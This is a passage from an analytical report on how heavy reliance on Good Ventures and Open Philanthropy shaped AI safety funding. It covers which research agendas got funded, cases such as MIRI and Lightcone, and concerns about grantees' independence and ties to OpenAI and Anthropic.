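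| Niche's total | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Rest of the field's total | 118.75 | 123.75 |

The donor has moved 5% of its budget from the niche to the rest of the field, cutting the niche's income by 80% and raising the rest of the field's by about 4%. To make up the loss, the other donors would have to increase the niche's share of their money from 5% to 25%, which they could do only by taking money from other grantees.

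In a field with ten equal donors, the same decision by one of them would cost the niche 10%.

The usual measures of concentration would not show the damage. The large donor still supplies 80% of the field's money, so the field's effective number of funders hasn't changed. Funding within the niche may even look more diverse, because the dominant donor has left.

### Todd's estimates

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, tried to put numbers on the real situation after serving as an evaluator in SFF's 2024 round. In December of that year, Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, made four estimates:

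- Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety.
- Groups that could get its money often received 80% of their funding from it.
- Many groups that couldn't had access to only about 25% of the philanthropic money available.
- In the SFF round, those groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher.

The last estimate means that a project without access to Good Ventures had to look 1.5 to 3 times as valuable per dollar as one with access before anyone would fund it. A new donor could therefore do more good by supporting the better projects without access. Todd thought a donor could also do somewhat better than Good Ventures by giving to groups it did fund, because this would make them less dependent on it.

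Todd called the 25% a guess and the bar an estimate, and none of this came from a published calculation. He said he was speaking for himself, not for SFF or Tallinn. He had just spent weeks comparing applications, many from groups that had lost access to Good Ventures, so he knew that side of the comparison well. He had less direct evidence about the last project Good Ventures would have funded.

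The figures are at least consistent with other evidence. The most defensible count suggests that Open Philanthropy provided around 70% of the field's money in 2024. If so, everyone it ruled out had to compete for the remaining 30% or so, some of which was also restricted.

A rougher check on the bar uses Open Philanthropy's default assumption that halving the money in an area doubles the value of the next dollar. On that assumption, a niche that kept only 25% of its normal funding would have a bar four times higher. Todd's range of 1.5 to 3 times corresponds to a niche that kept between a third and two thirds of its funding, so other donors may have shifted some of their money towards the gaps. The difference could also just reflect how imprecise the guesses were.

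The estimates reflect more than the June decision. Todd listed four kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding: many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation; questions that would remain even if AI systems did what people wanted, such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive economic growth; the rationality community; and high school outreach. He also listed work that Good Ventures didn't fund, or didn't fully fund, for other reasons. This included political campaigns; more than 20 think tanks outside the United States, many of which didn't want to appear influenced by America; and projects that Open Philanthropy had judged too weak, such as most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

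Some groups on the second list would have struggled even without the June change. Technical research nonprofits such as FAR AI were still eligible, for example, but Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding them, partly because it had found it hard to hire grantmakers for that area.

### SFF spends more than planned

SFF had expected to give $5 million to $15 million in its main 2024 round but gave more than $19 million. Todd attributed this to the unusually good opportunities that Good Ventures had left for others. The round included $1.1 million for the Center for AI Safety's research and advocacy and $1.6 million for its separate political arm. The center was not receiving money from Open Philanthropy.

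The overshoot is weaker evidence than it appears, because SFF's rounds had been exceeding their estimates since well before the June decision. SFF did not increase its yearly giving to replace Good Ventures. Its total fell by about $18 million from 2023 to 2024, and the end of Lightspeed Grants explains only about half of the drop.

Todd thought large gaps remained. SFF gave $250,000 to SecureBio, which works on biological risks and how AI affects them, and he would have been happy to see it receive $1 million. Non-Trivial, a programme for high school students, was about $1 million short of funding. SFF published a list of organisations that would have received more if it had distributed another $5 million or $10 million, though Todd warned that the evaluators had put less thought into those amounts.

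Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Todd's post that it had convinced him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares than he otherwise would have, so that he could donate quickly. Todd had heard that newer donors, such as McCaleb's Navigation Fund, were starting to make larger grants, and he expected others to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

### Lightcone runs short

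After the 2024 decision, Good Ventures would not accept any further recommendations to fund Lightcone Infrastructure, whose funding had already shrunk. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records an earlier award of $4.5 million over two years. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records a smaller award of $2.96 million, also over two years. Most of the smaller award was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

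In late 2024 Habryka asked the public for donations in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Lightcone needed about $3 million for the next 12 months and had around $200,000 in the bank, enough for about three and a half weeks. It had already cut its annual spending from $8 million to about $3 million.

Good Ventures' exit was only part of the reason Lightcone lost funding. Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had lost two thirds of its 2022 funding because the FTX Future Fund had collapsed and Open Philanthropy had stopped giving. Another sixth would go towards settling with FTX's estate, leaving one sixth. If the two funders had given Lightcone about the same amount, FTX's collapse accounted for half of Lightcone's former income, counting the settlement, and Good Ventures' exit for a third.

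The settlement also reduced what Lightcone could get from its remaining large funder. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from FTX and spent the equivalent of another 15% on legal fees. Tallinn and an associated fund advanced $1.7 million towards the settlement. In return, Tallinn would pay only half of any future grants that SFF's evaluators recommended for Lightcone, until the amount held back reached $1.29 million. SFF's strict conflict-of-interest rules already barred about half of the evaluators from recommending money for Lightcone, because they were friends with its staff. In such a small community, a grantee may be able to get much less from a second funder than that funder's total budget suggests.

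Open Philanthropy's own research gave it little reason to drop Lightcone. In 2020 it asked people who were doing good work in its priority areas what had helped them get there, and it gave more weight to people whose work it expected to matter most. Habryka's appeal reported the resulting cost per unit of impact:

| Organisation | Cost per unit of impact |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme for high school students | $9 |
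| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $273 |

The two organisations that did best in the survey were both on Todd's list of those that had lost access to Good Ventures funding. The survey was four years old and only one of many things Open Philanthropy considered, and SPARC's figure ignored the value of its volunteers' time. Still, the result fits Good Ventures' statement that the exits did not reflect the value of the work.

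Other donors kept Lightcone going. Buterin and McCaleb had each given $1 million in 2023, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Donations in 2025 roughly matched the $3.1 million that Lightcone needed beyond its earnings. By the end of 2025 most of its support came from private individuals, and it was asking for another $2 million. It expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone no longer depended on one foundation, but it now had to spend time every year persuading many donors, which a single two-year grant had once made unnecessary.

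### Good Ventures partly reverses the decision

On 1 October 2025 Berger added an update under his original post, saying that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future. Open Philanthropy was still deciding whether to invite applications for digital minds work.

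Berger didn't think this changed much in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and could often direct money to promising projects that Good Ventures didn't want to fund. He did not mention the rationality community. A couple of months later, Lightcone reported that political or institutional constraints still kept many of its former institutional funders from supporting it, or led them to give much less.

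The update came almost 16 months after the announcement. Researchers who had found other support in the meantime could apply again, but a group with only a few months of reserves would have had to find a new donor or close long before then.

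## How dependence on a few donors affected which research was done

A research agenda is a family of projects with a common method or aim, such as studying a model's internal workings or testing whether it can deceive people. When a research group closes for lack of money, its agenda may end too. Critics of funder concentration worry that this happens across the field, so that one dominant funder's judgement leaves AI safety with fewer agendas than several independent funders would support with the same money.

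Dependence on a few donors can only affect which research is done if the dominant funder turns down agendas that other competent funders would support but can't afford to keep going. Researchers also have to react by switching topics, leaving the field or never entering it.

A narrow set of grants doesn't prove that dependence on a few donors affected which research was done. The unfunded agendas may be worse than the funded ones, or there may be no good researchers to work on them. Stronger evidence would be an agenda that the main funder rejected but that independent evaluators rated highly, or that succeeded with other funding. Sudden changes in funding also show whether researchers change topics in response.

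### What independent funders would change

Suppose a field has 20 possible agendas, of which 5 are good and 15 are bad. Each funder misjudges an agenda 30% of the time, whether it is good or bad, and divides its money equally among the agendas it likes. The total budget is the same in each case.

| | Good agendas with some money | Bad agendas with some money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 3.5 | 4.5 |
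| Three funders who judge independently | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Three funders who make the same mistakes | 3.5 | 4.5 |

*Average numbers.*

In all three cases, about 44% of the money goes to good agendas. The independent funders are no better at picking good agendas, but they spread the money over more of them, so almost every good one gets some. This helps a lot if a single success would be enough and the first dollars matter most, but much less if an agenda needs a large laboratory to make progress.

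### How Open Philanthropy divided its technical grants

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) classified the grants Open Philanthropy listed under AI risk by research area, leaving out policy grants. The pseudonymous writer spent a few hours on the analysis and relied mostly on the grants' names. In October 2024, the database listed $28 million of technical grants for that year, 68% of which went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do.

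Funding for everything else had fallen sharply:

| Year | Technical grants excluding evaluations, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 62.1 |
| 2023 | 43.4 |
| 2024, projected | 10.8 |

The fall was probably real, but smaller than the 83% these figures imply. The projection appears to scale up ten months of listed grants to a full year, so it misses grants that Open Philanthropy had approved but not yet listed. Open Philanthropy later reported committing roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and spending roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents. If the second figure is part of the first, at most about $25 million went to other technical safety research, 60% less than in 2022.

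Many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker defended the emphasis by arguing that test results can persuade people to pay for safeguards, even though a test doesn't make a model safer by itself. That is a reasonable choice for one funder, but it matters more when that funder supplies most of the field's philanthropic money, because a researcher with no interest in benchmarks then has few other places to apply.

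### Who funds which agendas

A funder can specialise without narrowing the field if others pay for the rest. The best available list is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which describes 74 agendas and names funders for most of them. Counting those names gives this picture:

| Area | Agendas | Name Coefficient Giving | Name SFF or Tallinn, but not Coefficient | Other funders only | No funder given |
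|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and training of current models | 25 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Internal workings of models | 14 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Safety by design | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Using AI to supervise AI | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Theory | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Several AIs, or AI and society | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 4 | 32 | 12 |

*Five of the 26 also name SFF or Tallinn. "Other funders only" includes one agenda whose funding the review calls unclear.*

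Coefficient Giving is listed as a funder of 26 of the 30 research agendas supported by either of the two largest donors, but of only about a third of all agendas, because AI companies, governments and universities pay for much of the rest. Funding is therefore less concentrated across the whole field than within philanthropy, although much of the companies' money pays their own staff.

These counts don't measure amounts of funding, and an entry that lists no funder may still have one. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, with money from Coefficient, and did not collect funding figures. The review lists no funder for AI control, the work on models that try to get around safety measures, although Coefficient has funded Redwood Research to do it. It also lists none for reverse engineering, the work of identifying a model's internal algorithms, which occupies an estimated 100 to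 200 full-time researchers. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), was meant to show funders what others had already paid for, but this proved hard.

Four agendas have SFF but not Coefficient among their listed funders. Three of them concern how AI should fit into human communities or how several AI systems interact. The fourth, developmental interpretability, studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Its listed funders are Manifund, SFF and EA Funds. Its best-known group is Timaeus, which Manifund's regrantors funded three years before Coefficient made its $160 million grant.

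Timaeus is the clearest example of smaller funders backing an agenda well before the largest funder made a large commitment to it. Timaeus would probably have survived without the smaller funders, but an earlier start matters in a field where many people think time is short.

### Agent foundations and MIRI

The example critics mention most often is agent foundations, a kind of mathematical research that MIRI led for years. Its supporters think nobody can safely build a superhuman AI without first understanding what goals and agency are. Open Philanthropy doubted the research from the start.

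In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to review MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could support. It gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, and larger grants followed:

| Year | General support for MIRI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.5 million | 1 year |
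| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | 2 years |

The 2017 increase came partly because a respected machine learning researcher gave a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. About $1.5 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, whom Open Philanthropy was advising.

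Open Philanthropy directed more than $14 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), even though it had judged MIRI's central research unpromising. In 2021 MIRI also received about $20 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin and an anonymous donor, so it could have continued the work without Open Philanthropy. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would focus on policy and public communication because its leaders thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It closed its agent foundations team that year.

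The people who carried on outside MIRI had fewer options. By late 2024, according to Benjamin Todd, Open Philanthropy considered most agent foundations work too weak to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did support it in 2025:

| Recipient | Main panel | Freedom panel | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
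| AFFINE, two projects | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |

*Rounded. The Fairness panel recommended nothing for any of them.*

The total is about $1.67 million, or 5% of what SFF recommended in the round, which is a lot for such a small area. *A qualitative case for LTFF* estimates that $1 million pays for roughly 10 years of one person's work, so SFF's money would cover about 17 years. Arb Research estimates that most theory agendas have between 1 and 10 full-time researchers. A second funder far smaller than Good Ventures can therefore sustain this kind of research, because it needs salaries but little computing power. The same amount would make little difference to an agenda that has to train large models.

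It is harder to say whether SFF corrected a mistake or made one. Nate Soares, who led MIRI and had co-written its research agenda, was an evaluator on the main panel. But the Freedom panel, which included neither Soares nor MIRI's other leader, recommended slightly more for these six recipients than the main panel did. So at least some people outside MIRI thought the work deserved money, though the evaluators mostly came from the same community. No agent foundations result has yet affected AI systems in a way that would settle the argument.

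### Open Philanthropy was slow to expand technical funding

The best evidence that concentration caused harm is Open Philanthropy's own review of 2024, in which it wrote that its technical safety spending had been "too slow" and that it was now catching up. It had struggled to hire senior grantmakers and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. It had also been slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more useful by letting researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

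Staffing made the problem worse, because a vacancy at one funder can leave a gap in the research even if nobody has judged the topic unimportant. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra was Open Philanthropy's only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety, and in 2024 she decided to concentrate on tracking AI progress. Open Philanthropy looked outside for a senior specialist to replace her, failed to find one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro late that year. It had also recognised early on that information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models, was important, but for several years nobody there was clearly responsible for it.

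Favaloro agreed that limited grantmaking capacity had held back technical grants for a year or two. But he said his team had looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. If he is right, more funders would have helped less than critics think, because good projects were also scarce.

That explanation partly depends on the funding itself. A project is ready to start when someone has already hired a team and tried out the idea, which usually takes money. If the largest funder spends less for two years, it will find fewer mature projects in the third year.

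Other funders acted sooner. Coefficient Giving later said it was glad that AISTOF had been supporting technical research before Coefficient Giving itself expanded. It also said that in some cases it wished other funders had made different bets from its own. But AISTOF's roughly $30 million could cover only a small part of any shortfall.

Suppose every funder in a field devotes the same share of its money to technical work. If a funder with 70% of the field's money mistakenly halves its technical grants, the field's technical funding falls by 35%. The same mistake by one of ten equal funders would reduce that funding by 5%.

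### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy tried to catch up through its $40 million call for technical proposals in early 2025. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* listed 21 research areas, marked 8 as favourites and set a high bar for 3:

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending AI systems | 5 | 4 | 0 |
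| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making models easier to understand | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Principled reasons to trust a model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The call set a high bar for new kinds of model that are easier to understand, conceptual research on the risks, and entirely new ways to align superintelligent AI. It encouraged applicants considering several topics to avoid these three. It was also open to work outside its list of topics, but gave priority to work within it.

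Open Philanthropy said its list of research areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and didn't claim they were the most important ones. A small team's background can shape a whole field this way, because someone with two ideas will probably submit the one whose area is marked as a favourite, and the other may never reach any funder.

Grantmakers have good reason to stick to familiar areas, because they will waste money if they can't tell strong work from weak work. But Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, also held researchers with new long-term approaches to superintelligence to a higher bar than those who wanted to improve a known method. This is harder to reconcile with the rest of the document, where Open Philanthropy said it was far from confident that any existing technique would keep working far beyond human ability, and that fundamental research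 seemed necessary. It may have expected many weak proposals on such an open-ended topic.

The list was still much broader than the grants of 2024. Only some of the 21 areas were evaluations, and several dealt with theory or the internal workings of models. The funder was not simply following fashion, since it also asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret.

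Open Philanthropy's call for proposals covered interactions between AI systems only in part, through work on whether models could collude or send each other hidden messages. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, explicitly includes risks from groups of interacting AI systems in its research agenda. The two agendas otherwise overlap considerably, since both cover oversight, control and failures of evaluation. This suggests that some of Open Philanthropy's priorities reflect what experts in the field generally think. If so, adding similar funders would have widened the range of research only a little.

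### Do researchers follow the money?

A dominant funder could do little to narrow the field if researchers kept working on their chosen topics regardless of what it wanted. Studies of academic science suggest that established researchers do not readily change topics. In a 2020 paper, the economist Kyle Myers compared the topics of targeted funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the earlier work of scientists who might apply. Scientists were much more likely to apply when a call was close to their existing work, and it took substantial extra money to attract those whose work was even slightly less similar.

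AI safety researchers are probably easier to move to new topics. Many are students or recent career changers who haven't spent 20 years building a laboratory around one subject, and the field's methods change quickly. But Myers's result suggests that early choices last. If a funder's priorities determine which topics newcomers learn, getting those researchers to switch ten years later could be expensive.

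Losing a grant also matters less when there are other funders. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000, using the scoring rules to separate the effect of the money from the applicant's quality. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attributed the small effect to rejected researchers usually finding money elsewhere.

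The main difference between American medical research and AI safety philanthropy is the number of alternative funders. A biologist rejected by one public agency can apply to others, or to disease charities and large private foundations. An AI safety researcher without an academic post might have three or four serious options, some of which share evaluators. A rejection by the largest funder should therefore do more damage than the 7% found in American medical research, though nobody has run a comparable study on AI safety grants.

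Researchers can also stay out of a field without being rejected. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while papers by outsiders increased by about 8%. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge a field's leader.

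The 8% can't be applied directly to Good Ventures, because a leading scientist isn't a funder. But the study shows why lists of rejected applications would understate any narrowing of AI safety research, because someone who believes the main funder dislikes their subject may never apply.

### Small grants and new topics

Researchers have studied the size of grants much more than the number of funders. In 2020 Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen screened 3,567 articles on whether to concentrate research money and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments in these articles favoured spreading the money more widely. Many of the empirical studies found that larger grants brought diminishing returns, or none.

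A 2023 study of Japanese life science and medicine is more relevant to research diversity. Ryosuke Ohniwa and colleagues counted how often funded researchers used keywords that were just emerging in their fields, before and after they received grants. Researchers with larger grants produced more of these keywords per person, but the smallest grants, below 5 million yen a year (roughly $40,000), produced the most per yen. Programmes that gave small amounts to a wide range of researchers, including those without outstanding records, also did well.

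These findings support making smaller grants more than they support adding donors, since a single funder can make many small grants, as the Japanese government does, and several funders can all make large grants to the same institute. In AI safety, grant size and choice of funder are linked, because Open Philanthropy's median grant was about ten times the size of the Long-Term Future Fund's. If the Japanese result carried over, moving money from large grants to regrantors and small funds would produce more new topics per dollar, even if the money came from the same donors.

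A new keyword doesn't necessarily mean a good idea, however, and some safety research can't be done cheaply. The computing power needed to test a defence on a frontier model can cost more than a junior researcher's salary.

### What a large expert funder can do better

The argument for more funders depends on the new funders' judgement being about as good as the dominant funder's. In the earlier example, two extra funders who were wrong half the time would mostly have added bad agendas. Expertise is scarce in a young field, and splitting a few skilled grantmakers among many small funds may leave each fund with nobody to check its choices.

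In a 2017 study of NIH peer review, Danielle Li found that reviewers were better at judging applications close to their own work, but also biased in favour of them. On balance, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Open Philanthropy's decision to concentrate on areas its evaluators knew may therefore have improved its individual grants. However, the NIH has many review panels with different specialities, while Open Philanthropy had one small technical team.

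A single private funder can also encourage exploration if it gives researchers enough freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports scientists for several years at a time, tolerates early failures and lets them change direction. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 HHMI scientists with similar prize-winning researchers who relied mainly on NIH grants. HHMI support increased the scientists' output of papers by about 39% and nearly doubled their number of papers in the most cited 1% of their fields. They also moved into new topics more often. The range of research may depend as much on the terms of grants as on the number of funders.

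Large funders can create agendas too. *New roles on my team*, a recruitment post from Open Philanthropy's technical safety team, described the team's job as working out which research would help most and building thriving fields around it. AI control is probably the team's best example of this. Coefficient Giving credits Redwood Research, which it funded, with pioneering this work, and the UK AI Security Institute now does it as well. Arb Research also lists people working on control at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and 22 publications and other outputs in a year. The companies might eventually have started similar work, but the agenda would probably have taken longer to emerge without an early funder.

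A large funder can also hedge by supporting people it disagrees with, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI, but this only protects against mistakes the funder suspects it might be making. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was sceptical about the returns to technical safety research in general, and dividing a small technical budget among more agendas would not have made it larger. AISTOF could spend more on that research because Open Philanthropy did not control its money.

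## How dependence on a few donors affected independence

Researchers who are free to choose their topics may still hesitate to say what they think. An AI safety group is fully independent only if it can criticise its funders, publish bad news about AI companies, and convince politicians and the public that nobody bought its conclusions. A think tank can write what it likes and still lose its audience in Congress because of who funds it.

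### Why a dependent group might keep quiet

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out what became known as resource dependence theory. They argued that an organisation depends on an outsider to the extent that it needs what the outsider provides, the outsider can decide freely who gets it, and few others provide it. The more dependent the organisation, the more it will go along with the outsider's wishes, though it will also look for other suppliers. Many AI safety nonprofits fitted this description because they relied on grants, Good Ventures could refuse anyone for any reason, and there were few other large donors.

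People may avoid criticizing a funder even if it never punishes anyone. For example, an institute's director might think there is a 5% chance that publicly attacking its largest funder would end the grant, and that other donors would replace a quarter of the lost money.

| Largest funder's share of the budget | Budget lost if the grant ends | Average loss from speaking out |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 3% |
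| 20% | 15% | 0.75% |

If one donor provides 80% of the institute's funding, the director risks having to close it, whereas at 20% the worst outcome is probably some layoffs. The director's 5% estimate could be far too high, but it still affects the decision.

Research on nonprofit finances has found that depending on one kind of income does only modest harm. In 2019 Jiahuan Lu, Weiwei Lin and Qiushi Wang combined 258 estimates from 23 studies and found that spreading revenue across sources slightly reduced nonprofits' financial vulnerability and barely changed their financial capacity. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined 40 studies the same year and also found a small benefit from diversifying.

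These results are only loosely relevant to AI safety. The studies mostly compare types of income, such as donations, fees and government grants, so a charity funded by donations counts as equally concentrated whether it has one donor or 10,000. They also measure financial health, which may have little to do with whether staff speak freely.

A 2004 study of American congregations and nonprofits by Mark Chaves, Laura Stephens and Joseph Galaskiewicz found that government money either made no difference to their political activity or was associated with more of it. But a government agency usually has to follow published rules, while a private donor can drop a grantee at will. If dependence on a funder makes grantees cautious, they would be expected to be more cautious towards a private donor.

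### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

The best-known complaint about pressure in this field concerns the academic paper *Democratising Risk*. In it, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing methods for studying existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) were not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm. They also criticised the ideas of several prominent scholars, some of whom were close to the field's main funders.

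When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published their paper, Cremer described how hard it had been to publish. It was the 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because the two expected them to be sceptical. She said some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. These scholars told the two privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

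Cremer's account is direct testimony that people were afraid of losing funding. It is much weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy's behaviour, because she reported no threat from the funder and wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified. Some reviewers also thought their paper lacked rigour, so part of the resistance to it may have been ordinary academic disagreement. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied that he was sorry they had to worry about funding, and offered to help people get money for in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas.

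### "Doing EA Better"

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, a group of effective altruists published a long essay, "Doing EA Better", under a pseudonym. An extract, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023), argued that the movement welcomed shallow criticism, such as telling a funder to rate a project 12% higher, but punished deep criticism, such as saying that its basic approach or leading figures were wrong.

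Their best example was an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The entry warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, and its writer used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. It did not win a prize, and someone who posted a related comment with further reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried deleted it after readers voted it down heavily.

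The writers said funding had discouraged them more than anything else. They believed funders who said they welcomed critical applicants, but they saw few deep critiques among funded projects. The grantmakers' backgrounds and opinions also seemed very similar to them. They suspected that an applicant who admitted unorthodox views to one funder would soon have a reputation with all of them.

One commenter asked for other cases in which critics had suffered. The writers answered that fear stops people from publishing, so they would expect few examples. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, since a lack of criticism could mean either that people are afraid or that they are mostly satisfied.

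Even anonymous surveys may not show what grantees think of their funders. A former grantmaker from another field wrote on a forum that such surveys had not done so for him, because grantees with a specific complaint would identify themselves by describing the grant. Another forum user started a *Criticism thread* about Open Philanthropy after noticing how few specific complaints there were about it.

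The essay proposed a separate foundation to pay for investigative reporting on effective altruism and other philanthropy. The foundation's minimum budget would be tied to the movement's other spending, so funders couldn't easily cut it after an unfavorable story. This would address the fear of losing funding more directly than a promise to be open-minded.

### Moskovitz's admission and the public critics

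In the 2024 discussion of Good Ventures' cuts, Oliver Habryka told Dustin Moskovitz that he was worried about chilling effects. Moskovitz replied that, going by Habryka's account, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended that and would try to reduce it.

Moskovitz's admission seems to have been only about Open Philanthropy's staff, and he was relying on Habryka's impression of them because he didn't work in their office. It still matters for grantees, because a grantmaker who feels unable to argue with the donor is less likely to defend an awkward applicant.

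Several people connected to grantees have criticised Open Philanthropy in public. In the same discussion, Habryka told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". Benjamin Todd, whose organisation 80,000 Hours had received large grants, told other donors later that year that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical research. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a long attack on Open Philanthropy's forecast of when very powerful AI would arrive. MIRI was then in the second year of its largest Open Philanthropy grant.

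Grantees could criticise the funder, sometimes harshly. But MIRI had received its large cryptocurrency gifts that year, and Habryka's Lightcone had lost most of its Open Philanthropy money by 2024. They were free to speak partly because they no longer depended on the funder, as resource dependence theory would predict. A junior researcher whose whole salary comes from one grant has less freedom to criticise.

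The testimony makes it likely that some people held back criticism because they worried about money. There is no comparable evidence that Open Philanthropy stopped funding a grantee for criticising it. A useful test would be to compare how openly grantees criticise the funder when it pays 80% of their budget and when it pays 20%, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's ties to the companies its grantees study began with OpenAI. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He later said the grant was partly meant to get a board seat for a few years and help with OpenAI's early governance.

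The grant and the seat were public from the start, and critics responded quickly. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. This is plausible, since its earlier grants to the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and MIRI add up to about $7.3 million. Hoffman argued that the best-known funder of AI safety now had a public stake in OpenAI's success, which was more valuable to OpenAI than the money.

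People still disagree about what the seat achieved. An unsigned answer in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* is probably by Moskovitz, since its writer had been on the board of Vicarious, an AI company Moskovitz backed. The writer said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He saw effectively no chance that the grant had decided whether OpenAI would exist, and thought that without it OpenAI would most likely have had to raise money and set up its for-profit company sooner.

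Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of producing a very impressive model. At those hypothetical odds, $100 million would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The roughly $130 million that OpenAI later said it had received in donations would give a 73% chance, so the $30 million grant would have added about ten percentage points. If OpenAI could have spent the full $1 billion its original backers had pledged, the grant would have added almost nothing.

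The anonymous writer rejected the comparison. Investors in Vicarious had funded further research because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress, without waiting for a major success.

### Personal and financial ties to Anthropic

The links to Anthropic are closer. Former OpenAI staff, including Daniela Amodei, founded the company in 2021. Amodei, its president, is married to Karnofsky. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported the marriage and several other ties.

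| Person | Role in AI safety funding | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Largest donor, on Open Philanthropy's board | Early investor and nonvoting board observer |
| Holden Karnofsky | Led Open Philanthropy, then its AI strategy | Married to the president; joined the staff in 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants | One of four directors in 2023 |
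| Jason Matheny | Runs RAND, a grantee | Joined the trust that helps oversee the company in 2023 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Second-largest donor | Led its first big funding round in 2021 |

A group that wanted to avoid money from Anthropic's investors would have had to turn down both of the field's largest donors. Moskovitz had other business ties to AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Asana in 2016, and in 2025 Moskovitz said that two leading AI companies were Asana customers.

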